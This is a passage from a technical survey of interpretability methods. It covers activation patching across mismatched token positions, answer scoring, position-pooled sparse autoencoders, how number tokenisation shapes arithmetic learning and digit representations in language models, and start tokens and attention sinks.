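The researcher wants to know where the model stores the payer's name. For each layer and position, she copies the source vector into the target run and measures how much the answer shifts from "Anna" to "Mary".

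The vector at the last token after the last layer completely determines the prediction, so copying it from the source's "thanked" to the target's "thanked" must change the answer to "Mary". But if the program matches positions by number, it copies the vector at the source's position 10 to the target's position 10, which is "He". No attention step follows the last layer, so the change can't reach "thanked", and the plot shows an effect of exactly zero.

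The mismatch can also produce misleading effects. At position 8, the program overwrites the vector of "John" with that of a full stop. The answer may change because the recipient's name is missing, and the plot would wrongly suggest that this position holds the payer's name. Even position 4, where both prompts have 830, is mismatched, because in the target these are only the first three digits of a larger number.

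The simplest solution is to replace 8302 with a three-digit number, such as 417, so that both prompts have ten tokens. If the lengths have to differ, the researcher can match positions by role, pairing the source's position 5 with the target's position 6, and so on to the end. But the number still has one position in the source and two in the target, with no natural pairing. The moved vectors may also contain information about their old positions, since GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding.

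*reward-lens* (2026) is a library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models. It patches between a preferred and a rejected answer, which usually differ in length. The library copies vectors from the source answer to the target by position number. If the source is longer, the library drops its last vectors, and if it is shorter, the last positions of the target keep their own vectors. Wherever the two answers are worded differently, the same position number may refer to unrelated words.

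### Many prompts at once

Researchers usually use hundreds of prompts to find a circuit, the smallest part of a model that can perform a task. Most automatic methods avoid having to align token positions across these prompts by adding up each connection's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues show two ways these totals can mislead. If a connection scores +100 at one position and −90 at another, its total is only 10, so an important connection looks unimportant. Conversely, a connection that scores 5 at each of thirty positions totals 150 and ranks above one that scores 100 at a single decisive position.

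They measured both effects in the smallest GPT-2, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They ranked the connections with and without the cancellation and compared the top 1% of each ranking. The two lists differed by 17.1%, while lists made with the same method from different samples of the data differed by 3.9%. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

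Haklay and colleagues' method scores every connection separately at each position and includes the connections that attention makes between positions. On the Greater-Than test, its circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than the older method's and matched the full model about as well. All the prompts in that test have the same number of tokens. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, a list of labelled spans such as "subject" or "start year". "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another then count as the same place, and the program adds up the scores within each span.

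Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote some of these schemas. Given only the text, it put all four digits of the start year into one span. When it was also given the tokens that affected GPT-2's answer most, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-written schema does, and the smaller circuits matched GPT-2's behaviour better. Schemas still require the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" need separate datasets if the answer is the first name in one and the second name in the other.

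### Scoring the answer

Many patching experiments score only the first token of the answer. Suppose the right answer is 8302 and the wrong one is 8309. If the tokeniser splits numbers into three-digit groups from the left, both answers begin with the token 830, so the difference between their first-token scores is zero whatever the researcher patches. In Singh and Strouse's addition test, GPT-3.5's wrong answers to the 400 hardest problems nearly always began with the correct three digits, so a first-token score would have counted almost all of them as correct.

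The researcher can add 830 to the end of the prompt and compare the scores for 2 and 9, or she can score the whole answer:

```
log p(answer | prompt) = Σ_k log p(token_k | prompt, answer tokens before k)
```

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) scores whole responses in this way. It copies layers between a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, and measures how much more probable the preferred response is than the rejected one. Both models process the same sequence, so their positions match. Longer answers usually get lower totals, because each token adds another negative term. Comparing the same two answers before and after a patch is therefore safer than comparing totals for answers of different lengths.

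The type of score can also change where an effect seems to be. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL on factual questions. Its ratio for how strongly the subject's last token stands out was 4.33 with probability as the score, but only 1.22 with the difference in logits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides others, and recommends using at least one measure that is roughly linear in the logits.

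Spaces cause errors that are easier to miss. After "He thanked", the expected token is "␣Mary". A program that looks up the id of "Mary" instead returns the wrong token's score without warning. A name at the start of a prompt may also split into a different number of tokens than the same name later in the prompt.

In Llama 3 and GPT-4, the next token after "36 + 59 =" is a separate space whether the model is about to write 95 or 85, so the first token's score can't be used to distinguish the two answers. Ameisen and colleagues use the prompt `calc: 36+59=`, which a number can follow without a space. Ending the prompt with a space also works for Llama 3, but in GPT-2 the prompt would then end partway through a token.

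These mistakes are cheap to catch before the main experiment:

- Print both prompts as lists of tokens, with spaces visible, and count them. Either both should have a start token or neither should.
- Write down the role of every position to be patched and check that it is the same in both prompts.
- Encode the prompt and the answer separately and then together. The tokens should be the same.
- Check that the two possible answers differ in their first token. If they don't, score a later token or the whole answer.
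- Run both prompts without any patch and check that the model gives the expected answers.
- Copy a run into itself, which should change nothing. Then copy the source's last vector after the last layer to the target's last position, which should reproduce the source's answer.

The last check would have exposed the mistake in the example immediately.

### Where token-by-token displays mislead

A token position shows where a vector is, but the vector can contain much more than the token printed above it. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions two assumptions behind many displays: that the vector at a position still represents the original token after many layers, although each attention step adds information from other positions, and that a large attention weight shows an important relation between two tokens. Haklay and colleagues also consider it unclear whether a strong weight means that one position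 affects the result at another.

This kind of display can miss properties of a whole text. In an example from Der and colleagues, a chatbot wrongly replied that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. A standard SAE found features for digits and numerical reasoning. An SAE trained on the average of the whole reply also found one for "incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". They picked this example by hand to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how often a standard SAE misses such a property.

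Feature labels based on single tokens can also be wrong. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses features that supposedly detect backtracking, the point where a model gives up one line of reasoning and tries another. Models often write "wait" when they backtrack. A feature that responds to that word would also respond to "Please wait by the entrance", and it would miss a sentence that proposes turning back and trying another route but doesn't contain the word.

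Ameisen and colleagues report a similar problem with their own labels. They labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that usually followed it, but tests on all two-digit additions showed that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Testing every case is possible for small additions but not for most other topics.

Because the attribution graph holds the attention pattern fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular token. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that token, which is presumably that "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the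 list but doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe their published accounts as "simplified stories".

These are good reasons to distrust a label or a plot on its own, but they don't undermine the argument from architecture, which is about where the vectors are and doesn't require the vector at "Sally" to mean only "Sally". A researcher can also test an explanation by changing the vectors. In the acronym example, suppressing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA". Across many pairs of features, the influence that the graphs predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. The predictions were much less accurate many layers further on, so explanations with many steps need more checking.

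Scoring three connections between any two positions, as Haklay and colleagues do, can also recover some of the missing information about attention. One connection carries the information that attention moves, and the other two affect the attention weight. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, these scores could in principle show which earlier vectors make the model attend to "Sally".

### Pooling across positions

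Several recent methods still analyse token vectors but no longer treat each one in isolation. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reserves part of the SAE for high-level features and trains these to respond similarly at neighbouring tokens, while the other features can change from token to token. *Priors in Time* (2025) notes that later tokens can have more context to represent, although standard SAEs are designed on the assumption that about the same number of features are active at every token. The paper's method splits each vector into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets the SAE learn how long each feature should last.

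Der and colleagues instead average the vectors over one turn of a conversation and train the SAE on the result. Suppose a turn has four tokens, each a different word. The topic contributes 1 to all four vectors, while each word contributes 1 to only one of them. In the average, the topic still contributes 1, but each word contributes only a quarter. Averaging also makes attribution graphs much smaller, because they need nodes for each turn instead of each token.

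The cost is visible in the reconstruction errors for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from always predicting a vector of zeros:

| SAE trained on | Error for turn averages | Error for single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Both (nested) | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The SAE trained only on averages is worse than useless for single tokens, so it can't help with a question about one bracket or digit. The nested version trains half of its features to reconstruct the average and all of them to reconstruct single tokens, and it does nearly as well on each task as an SAE trained only for that task. Averaging also gives every position the same weight, but Der and colleagues point out that models sometimes concentrate information at particular tokens.

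Wang and colleagues average over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. One of their SAEs reconstructs the average of its own passage, and another predicts the average of a neighbouring passage, which makes the exact wording less useful. They sampled 1,000 features from each SAE for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In the SAE that reconstructs its own passage, 34.8% of the sampled features represented a stable concept that no simple rule about words or punctuation could explain, compared with 17.2% in a standard SAE. In texts without the usual cue words, the same passage-level SAE found 66% of backtracking cases, while token-level SAEs found less than 5%. The SAE that predicts the neighbouring passage was better at finding passages from the same document that had few words in common. These tasks all concern the meaning of longer passages, where averaging should help most.

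*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) criticises the field's focus on predicting single tokens. It also finds that simple probes can identify the genre of a whole chunk of text from a model's vectors.

Concept Lens, Gong and colleagues' answer to the "black hole" problem, starts from the tokens that an ordinary lens finds. The model receives the original prompt and a likely first token, such as "black", and generates complete phrases. The method then puts each phrase into a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember it, followed by the unrelated sentence "The capital of France is Paris." It uses the vectors at that sentence to get a direction for the phrase, then compares that direction with the vector under study.

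To check these directions, Gong and colleagues took 500 single-token words and split each one in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". In all five models they tested, the direction obtained from the two pieces matched the original word best in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for using the first piece or the average of both.

The full method is less reliable. On 2,400 prompts that hint at a concept without naming it, the concept appeared among the top ten results 36.6% of the time with the J-lens and 54.5% with another lens, averaged over the models. An older method that needs a list of concepts in advance reached 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases, so the main weakness is the search for candidates. The model proposes the candidates from the prompt, so a phrase could appear because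 it suits the text, even if the vector doesn't contain it. Gong and colleagues therefore replaced one concept's direction with another's inside the model, and the answers shifted towards the new concept.

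## What happens inside the model when a number is one token or several

To answer "347 + 231 =", a model with three-digit tokens has to work out all of 578 in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers. A model with single-digit tokens only has to produce the 5 in its first pass and can work out the 7 and the 8 in the next two.

This changes what the model learns from. During training, a program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model to make that token more probable. The quantity it tries to reduce, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the token's probability:

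```
one token:      loss = − log p(578)
three tokens:   loss = − log p(5) − log p(7 | 5) − log p(8 | 5, 7)
```

A random guess at a three-digit answer is right one time in a thousand whether the answer is one token or three, since (1/10)³ is 1/1000. With three tokens, each digit has its own term in the loss, so a model that has learned only the hundreds digit has a lower loss than one that guesses at random. With one token, the model gets no credit for probability it assigns to a wrong number, even if that number shares digits with the right answer. For this reason, *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* argues that output tokens are the unit of supervision, and that two models with different number tokens have learned different tasks from the same text.

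### Separating the question from the answer

An ordinary model uses one tokeniser for both reading and writing, so comparing Llama 3 with Gemma can't show whether input or output tokenisation matters. The paper's experiment separates the two by training small transformers on nothing but three-digit addition. Some models read 347 as one token and others as three, and the answer was independently set to be one token or three. A model with whole input and split output, for example, saw `347 · + · 231 · = · 5 · 7 · 8`.

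Each network had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters. They shared a vocabulary of the numbers 0 to 999, the two signs and a filler token. Only the answer counted towards the loss. For each of the four combinations, the researchers tried 18 training settings with ten random seeds (starting points) each, for a total of 720 models.

The main experiment used reversed numbers, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. This puts the units digit first, so each digit of the answer depends only on its own column and the columns before it, as in addition on paper. When each number is a single token, reversal only changes which token stands for which number.

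The fully split models learned quickly with every seed, while the models with whole input and whole output often failed to learn the task. The mixed models behaved like whichever of these two had the same output tokens. On this evidence, how the output is tokenised determines how easily a model learns.

The results for the best models are less clear-cut. The table shows the share of completely correct answers on 500 new problems, averaged over the checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that the researchers chose for their high accuracy. The figures for normal digit order come from a repeat of the experiment, and each is the average of the four scores listed for that combination.

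| Input | Output | Reversed digits | Normal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Split | Whole | 0.989 | 0.957 |
| Whole | Split | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Whole | Whole | 0.853 | 0.899 |

With reversed digits, splitting only the input helped as much as splitting only the output. If only the output tokenization mattered, the models with split input and whole output should have stayed near 0.853. The claim in the paper's abstract that the differences are "largely invariant to input tokenization" fits the training curves but not these scores.

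The curves and the scores also come from different training runs. The published comparison of the mixed models uses a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 0.0001, but all ten of those models' best checkpoints with reversed digits used a rate ten times higher. Whole-number output evidently makes training less reliable, but a well-tuned model can still learn the task if it reads the numbers digit by digit.

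With normal digits, the scores vary more with the output side than with the input side. But the models with whole input and output have the same task in both columns apart from the labels, and their averages still differ by almost five points. The choice of seeds and checkpoints alone can therefore produce a gap of that size.

### Which digits are present at the equals sign

The researchers also trained probes on the residual stream at the equals sign, where the model predicts the first token of its answer. Each probe predicted one digit of the result from one layer, and chance accuracy was about 10%.

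With reversed digits, the results again depended mainly on how the output was tokenised. In models with split output, a linear probe could read the units digit, which comes first, but its accuracy on the tens and hundreds stayed near chance at every layer. In models with whole output, the probe could read all three digits by the last layer, although the units digit was harder to read when the input was also whole.

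The whole-output result is expected, because the final vector has to select one token out of a thousand and so must contain information about all three digits. The missing digits in the split-output models are more informative. Later positions can attend to the equals sign, so a model could have calculated the tens and hundreds there in advance and used them afterwards, but these models apparently don't. The paper calls this the minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that a model computes what its next token requires and has no direct incentive to compute more.

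A different kind of probe might find a digit that the first one missed, so the researchers also tried more flexible probes. The results were broadly similar. The main exception was in models that read each number as one token but write the answer as several, where the middle layers showed a signal for the later digits. The researchers attribute this signal to the probe doing part of the addition itself, because it was gone by the last layer.

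Normal digit order makes looking ahead necessary. In 347 + 256 = 603, the hundreds digits add up to 5, but the first digit of the answer is 6. The units produce a carry, the tens then add up to 10, and a second carry reaches the hundreds. The repeat of the experiment gave these probe accuracies at the last layer of the split-output models:

| Digit of the answer | Input | Reversed digits | Normal digits |
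|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Split | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Second | Whole | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Third | Split | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Third | Whole | 0.18 | 0.56 |

So a model does represent later digits when the current digit depends on them. The third digit is less readable than the second, which is consistent with how carrying works: a carry from the units reaches the hundreds only if the tens digits add up to exactly 9, which happens for one in ten random pairs of digits.

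The table also shows that, with normal digits, the second digit was far more readable in split-output models with whole input than in those with split input, although both kinds answered every test problem correctly. This difference, which the paper doesn't explain, suggests that output tokens alone don't determine what happens inside the model.

At the first position, the loss measures only how well the model predicts the hundreds digit, not whether it has fully worked out the rest of the answer. The model learns about carries from the other columns only because they help with that digit. The paper suggests that this could be one reason language models struggle with tasks that require looking ahead, but leaves testing this to later work. It also doesn't cover training that rewards a whole solution, or models that write out intermediate steps, both of which change how much a model has to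 work out in one pass.

### What papers say about number tokens

If the way numbers are split into tokens changes the task, an arithmetic benchmark that ranks Llama 3 against Qwen compares their tokenisers as well as their reasoning ability. To see whether researchers account for this, the same paper examined 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from four major language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL) in 2024 and 2025.

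| Papers | How they treat number tokens |
|---|---|
| 11 | State how the tested models split numbers |
| 83 | Compare single-digit and multi-digit models without mentioning the difference |
| 20 | Test only one of these types and don't mention it |
| 6 | Include a model with an undisclosed tokeniser and don't mention the subject |

Even among the 11, two mention number tokens only as background. Three discuss what the difference means for their comparisons, and none treats it as a question about output.

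The 83 papers aren't necessarily wrong. According to the survey, the effect could be anywhere from negligible to decisive, and readers can't judge it when a paper doesn't name the tokenisation. Singh and Strouse's experiment with commas, in which GPT-3.5 gained over 20 percentage points, shows that the effect can be large. The survey is fairly rough, because it found papers by words in their titles and its two categories put GPT-2's irregular number tokens together with Llama 3's regular ones.

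### Separate neurons for separate digits

Results from the small models show what training on addition alone can produce. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, tested whether large models trained on ordinary text calculate a number as a whole or digit by digit. It used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all write a three-digit result as one token.

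The researchers examined the neurons of the feed-forward steps, which are the values each step calculates before producing its output. The problems 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all require 7 + 1 in the units column. If a neuron responds similarly to these three and differently to problems with other units digits, it probably helps with the units. They scored every neuron this way for each column, using 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions without carries.

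They then used activation patching on one group of neurons at a time. For example, the target might be 347 + 231 = 578 and the source 261 + 512 = 773. If the units neurons handle only the units, copying their values from the source should change the target's answer from 578 to 573. The table shows how often the model's top answer changed in exactly this way across 200 pairs of additions.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
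|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

A random change to the network would almost never produce such precise hybrids, so the digits must be at least partly separate, but they are far from completely so. When the researchers patched the units neurons of Llama 3 8B, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The intended hybrid gained 31, and an answer with both the tens and units of the source gained 11. About 30 points went to numbers that weren't a combination of the two results. The researchers picked the selection threshold that worked best for each group, which makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

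The study calls these groups circuits, but they are far from the smallest part of a model that can do the task. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the feed-forward neurons in a layer belonged to one of them. The study also left out the attention heads, so it doesn't explain how the digits come together into a single token.

Carries seem to depend on something other than the units neurons. The target was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source was 347 + 415 = 762, where the units digits produce a carry. If the units neurons passed on that carry, the patched answer should be 582. The model instead shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but the old tens digit.

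These groups may also explain the "bag of heuristics" that other researchers have found in arithmetic, in which individual neurons follow simple rules such as "the result is even". Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron for even results among the units neurons and one for results from 900 to 999 among the hundreds neurons. Both could be parts of a digit-by-digit calculation. They made only a small check of the highest-scoring neurons, which doesn't show that all such rules are part of that calculation.

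In Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, which writes one digit at a time, the hundreds group contained 70% to 90% of the feed-forward neurons in each of the later layers. A tens group appeared in layers 28 to 31 and then shrank sharply, and there was no units group. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the model prepares the digit it is about to write and briefly checks the next column for a carry.

This resembles the small models with normal digit order, where the second digit was more readable than the third. But Gemma 2 differs from Llama 3 in its training data and architecture as well as its tokeniser, and it was the only single-digit model in the study. Patching its hundreds group raised the probability of the source's hundreds digit by about 90 percentage points, but the patch replaced most of the neurons, so this result would be expected under almost any account of the model.

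### Digits as points on a circle

The patching results concern the calculation at the end of the prompt. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) examines how a model represents a single number before it calculates. The paper starts from the errors of Llama 3 8B. When the model added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. If the correct answer was 833, a typical error would be 633 or 823, not 834, whereas a model that handled numbers as imprecise quantities should mostly miss by small amounts.

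This suggested that the model stores each digit separately. To test the idea, Levy and Geva trained probes that map a vector to a point on a circle, with the ten digits spaced evenly around it:

```
circle(t) = ( cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10) )
```

Each digit has a point on a circle; 7, for example, is at 252 degrees, or (−0.31, −0.95). For each digit of a number, the probe learns a matrix that maps the model's vector as close as possible to the correct point, and the angle of the resulting point gives the digit. Levy and Geva trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200.

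The probes recovered every base-10 digit correctly for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. With most other bases, accuracy was below about 20%. A probe that placed all 2,000 numbers on a single circle was correct less than 1% of the time.

The two models gave similar results even though Llama 3 reads 375 as one token and Mistral reads it as three. The probes always used the vector at the last token, so in Mistral, attention must have moved information about the earlier digits to the last digit's position. Levy and Geva leave out the first few layers because this takes a few layers to happen. After that, both models contain much the same information at a number's last token, and the same kind of probe can read it.

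Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses this form. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the 7, for example, should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit. Roughly half of the answers were at least close, for example with the right digit changed but off by one. Changing the number along a straight line instead of a circle worked less than 1% of the time. The circles clearly have some effect on the answer, but the model may also store the number in other ways, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3.

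### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a single formula to the whole number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, all of which are single tokens in these models. The formula describes the vector h at the token for a number a:

```
h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a,
         cos(2πa/2),   sin(2πa/2),
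         cos(2πa/5),   sin(2πa/5),
         cos(2πa/10),  sin(2πa/10),
         cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]
```

The first entry grows steadily with the number, and each pair after it goes round a circle once every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, like the thread of a screw, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use the name for all four circles together. The matrix C, which they fit to the model, converts these nine values into a full-length vector. For 37, they are:

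```
B(37) = [ 37,  −1, 0,  −0.81, 0.59,  −0.31, −0.95,  −0.68, 0.73 ]
```

The pair for period 10 depends only on the last digit, so it is the same as the point for the digit 7 in Levy and Geva's probe.

The model could then add two numbers by adding their angles, as with the clock hands of FoNE, the number encoding described earlier. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, after earlier work on small networks. For 37 + 25 = 62, the angles are:

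| Period | 37 | 25 | Sum of the angles | 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 360° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 432° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 90° | 223.2° | 223.2° |

A full turn is 360 degrees, so the last two columns agree in every row. The numbers 22 and 122 have the same position on every circle, because 100 is a multiple of all four periods. Only the first entry of B differs between these two results.

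The evidence that the model uses this helix comes from patching. The researchers ran a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced the vector at that number with the one their formula gives for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. Using the nine directions along which the vectors vary most raised it by up to 6.13, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by up to 3.09. Removing the helix from the vector hurt performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

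Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. The feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those from layer 19 onwards convert it into scores for the output tokens. However, they couldn't find the operation that combines the two helices into one. They suspect it uses identities such as cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

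The nine chosen directions did better than the helix for division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the vectors must contain other information that these tasks use. The helix of the sum also explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the two older models. A model like Gemma 2, which reads 37 as 3 and 7, would need extra steps to combine the digits before it could use such a method.

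### One structure or two?

Levy and Geva's circles and the helix match for the units digit but may differ for the tens digit. A separate circle for the tens digit would put every number from 30 to 39 at 108 degrees and 40 at 144 degrees. The helix's circle with period 100 places consecutive numbers, including 39 and 40, 3.6 degrees apart.

The probes may not be able to distinguish a separate circle for the tens digit from a smooth period-100 circle. If a probe rotates the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees, the numbers from 30 to 39 end up between 91.8 and 124.2 degrees. These are all within 18 degrees of 108, the angle for the digit 3, so they all round to 3. The same rotation works for every other tens digit, so a probe could read the tens digit perfectly from a vector with no tens circle. Noise would mainly affect numbers ending in 0 or 9, which are closest to the rounding boundaries,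 so a cluster of errors there would point to the smooth circle.

Baeumel and colleagues' patching gives some evidence that Llama 3 handles the tens separately, at least while calculating three-digit results. But their method changes neurons at the last token, so it doesn't show how the model represents the two input numbers. The helix and the digit groups could each describe a different stage of the same calculation.

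### How precisely a token's row represents its number

The vectors in these studies had passed through at least one layer, except in some of the helix fits. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) examines the embedding table, where each number token has a row that doesn't depend on the prompt. It covers Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all of which have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999.

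Their best probe compares a row with a set of sine and cosine waves for each possible number and picks the number that matches best. It has to identify numbers that were not in its training data, because each model has only one row for each number. The probe was almost perfect on nearly all the models but scored zero on random vectors or shuffled rows, so the order of the numbers can't come from the probe.

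These results are compatible with Levy and Geva's failure to read the whole value from one circle. Neighbouring numbers are very close together on a circle with 2,000 points, but a combination of fast and slow waves can separate them clearly.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its rows showed little of the wave pattern and the probe did badly on it, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. A model can evidently be good at arithmetic without this pattern in its embedding table, perhaps because later layers convert the numbers into a more useful form.

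Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether misread rows cause arithmetic errors. In OLMo 2 13B, 41% of wrong additions involved a number the probe had misread, but in Llama 3 8B the share was 8% for addition and zero for subtraction. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers also involved such numbers. A small experiment on Llama 3 1B gives more direct evidence. The probe misread four of the model's tokens: 0, 4, 977 and 999. After the researchers adjusted only those rows to fit the general pattern, the error rate on additions involving these numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, and the rate for multiplication fell from 8.5% to 7.7%.

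### Where the periodic pattern comes from

*Convergent Evolution* investigated what produces the pattern. It looked for components of the embedding rows that repeat at regular intervals as the number increases. In every model trained on ordinary text, the components with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out, whatever the architecture or tokeniser. They also stood out in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

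A strong component of this kind doesn't mean that the last digit is easy to read. The paper gives a simple example, in which each number n is represented by a single value:

```
e(n) = 5 · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)
```

With B at 0.03, numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 have values between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 have values between 40 and 43, so a linear probe can easily separate the two groups. With B at 31, the numbers 37, 38 and 47 have values of 128, 133 and 159, and numbers with different endings are mixed along the whole range. A linear probe can be right at most 10.9% of the time, even though the period-10 component is as strong as before.

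This also happened in trained networks. A transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, were trained on the same text with the same tokeniser. A linear probe could read the last digit well from the transformer's rows, but performed at chance on the LSTM's, even though their periodic component was stronger. A plot of the periods is therefore weaker evidence than a successful probe, and even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads.

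When a model learns addition from scratch, without any text, the tokeniser determines whether it reliably develops periodic patterns for numbers. The researchers trained transformers with 300 million parameters to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens. With both training algorithms they tried, the models developed clear patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When the sums were small enough for every number to be one token, the patterns varied with the algorithm and the random seed, and the probes stayed near chance.

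The explanation is in what each output token has to satisfy. When a long sum is cut into three-digit groups that line up by place value, each group of the answer follows the rule:

```
c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000
```

When numbers are split into three-digit tokens, a sum of 1153 becomes 153 and a carry. Because each token's value goes back to zero after 999, it fits on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which all divide 1000. If each number is a single token and sums stay at or below 999, values never go back to zero, so the task doesn't favour circles over other solutions.

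The tasks in this comparison differ in more than the number of tokens, since the short task had only about 500,000 different problems, which the models saw roughly 1,000 times each, while the long task had far more. Another experiment also supports the explanation, because models trained on six-digit addition in base 15 developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

The three-digit addition experiment at the start of this section partly tests whether single-token addition favours circular representations. In models that read and wrote each number as one token, circular probes failed to find the digits of the answer, as one would expect if it doesn't. But the probes found all three digits in models that read split numbers and wrote the answer as one token, so single-token output alone doesn't prevent a circular representation.

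## The start token and the first position

Many models use a start token, which comes before the text and does not represent a word. It often receives more attention than any word in the prompt, and the vectors at its position can contain values more than a thousand times larger than typical ones.

### How a start token enters the sequence

The tokeniser usually puts the start token's id before the others. "Hello world" then becomes three ids instead of two, and every word moves one position later. Llama and Mistral tokenisers add a start token, but Qwen and Pythia tokenisers do not, as Peng, Li and colleagues note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026). Researchers who want a start token for GPT-2 use its document separator.

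Models in the same family can differ in whether their tokenisers add a start token. *bos_token is not added in tokenizing text by default*, a 2024 report by the user khaimai, found that the tokeniser of Phi-3-medium left out the start token that the tokeniser of Phi-3-mini added. *Tokenizer not adding BOS*, by another user, andreasgrv, described a model whose settings list a start token with the id 1, although its tokeniser didn't add it.

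Chat software also inserts the messages into a chat template, a fixed pattern that contains the turn markers. Some templates also include the start token, and if the tokeniser then adds its own, the sequence begins with two start tokens. In a chat model without a start token, the first position usually holds the marker that opens the first turn.

### Why attention needs somewhere to go

An attention head calculates three vectors at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. It scores how well the query at position i matches the key at each position j, and the softmax formula converts these scores into the weights for averaging the values:

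```
s_ij     =  q_i · k_j / √d
α_ij     =  exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)        (m = 1 … i)
output_i =  Σ_j α_ij · v_j
```

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights α add up to one, so a head can't give zero weight to everything. Suppose a head responds to earlier mentions of a person's name, and none of the ten tokens so far is a name. If all the scores are 0, each token gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant values to the residual stream.

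The head can avoid this if one position gets a fairly high score from every query. With a score of 7 for the first position and 0 for the other nine, the first position gets a weight of 0.992. If its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. If one of the other nine tokens is a name that really matches the query and scores 10, it still gets 95% of the weight.

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its meaning. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) trace an explanation for these sinks to research on older models. Kobayashi and colleagues found in 2020 that heads in BERT, an early language model, gave large weights to separator tokens with small value vectors. Bondarenko and colleagues argued in 2023 that such heads had learned to do nothing. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so training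 keeps pushing the scores further apart. Bondarenko and colleagues connect this to extreme values elsewhere in the network.

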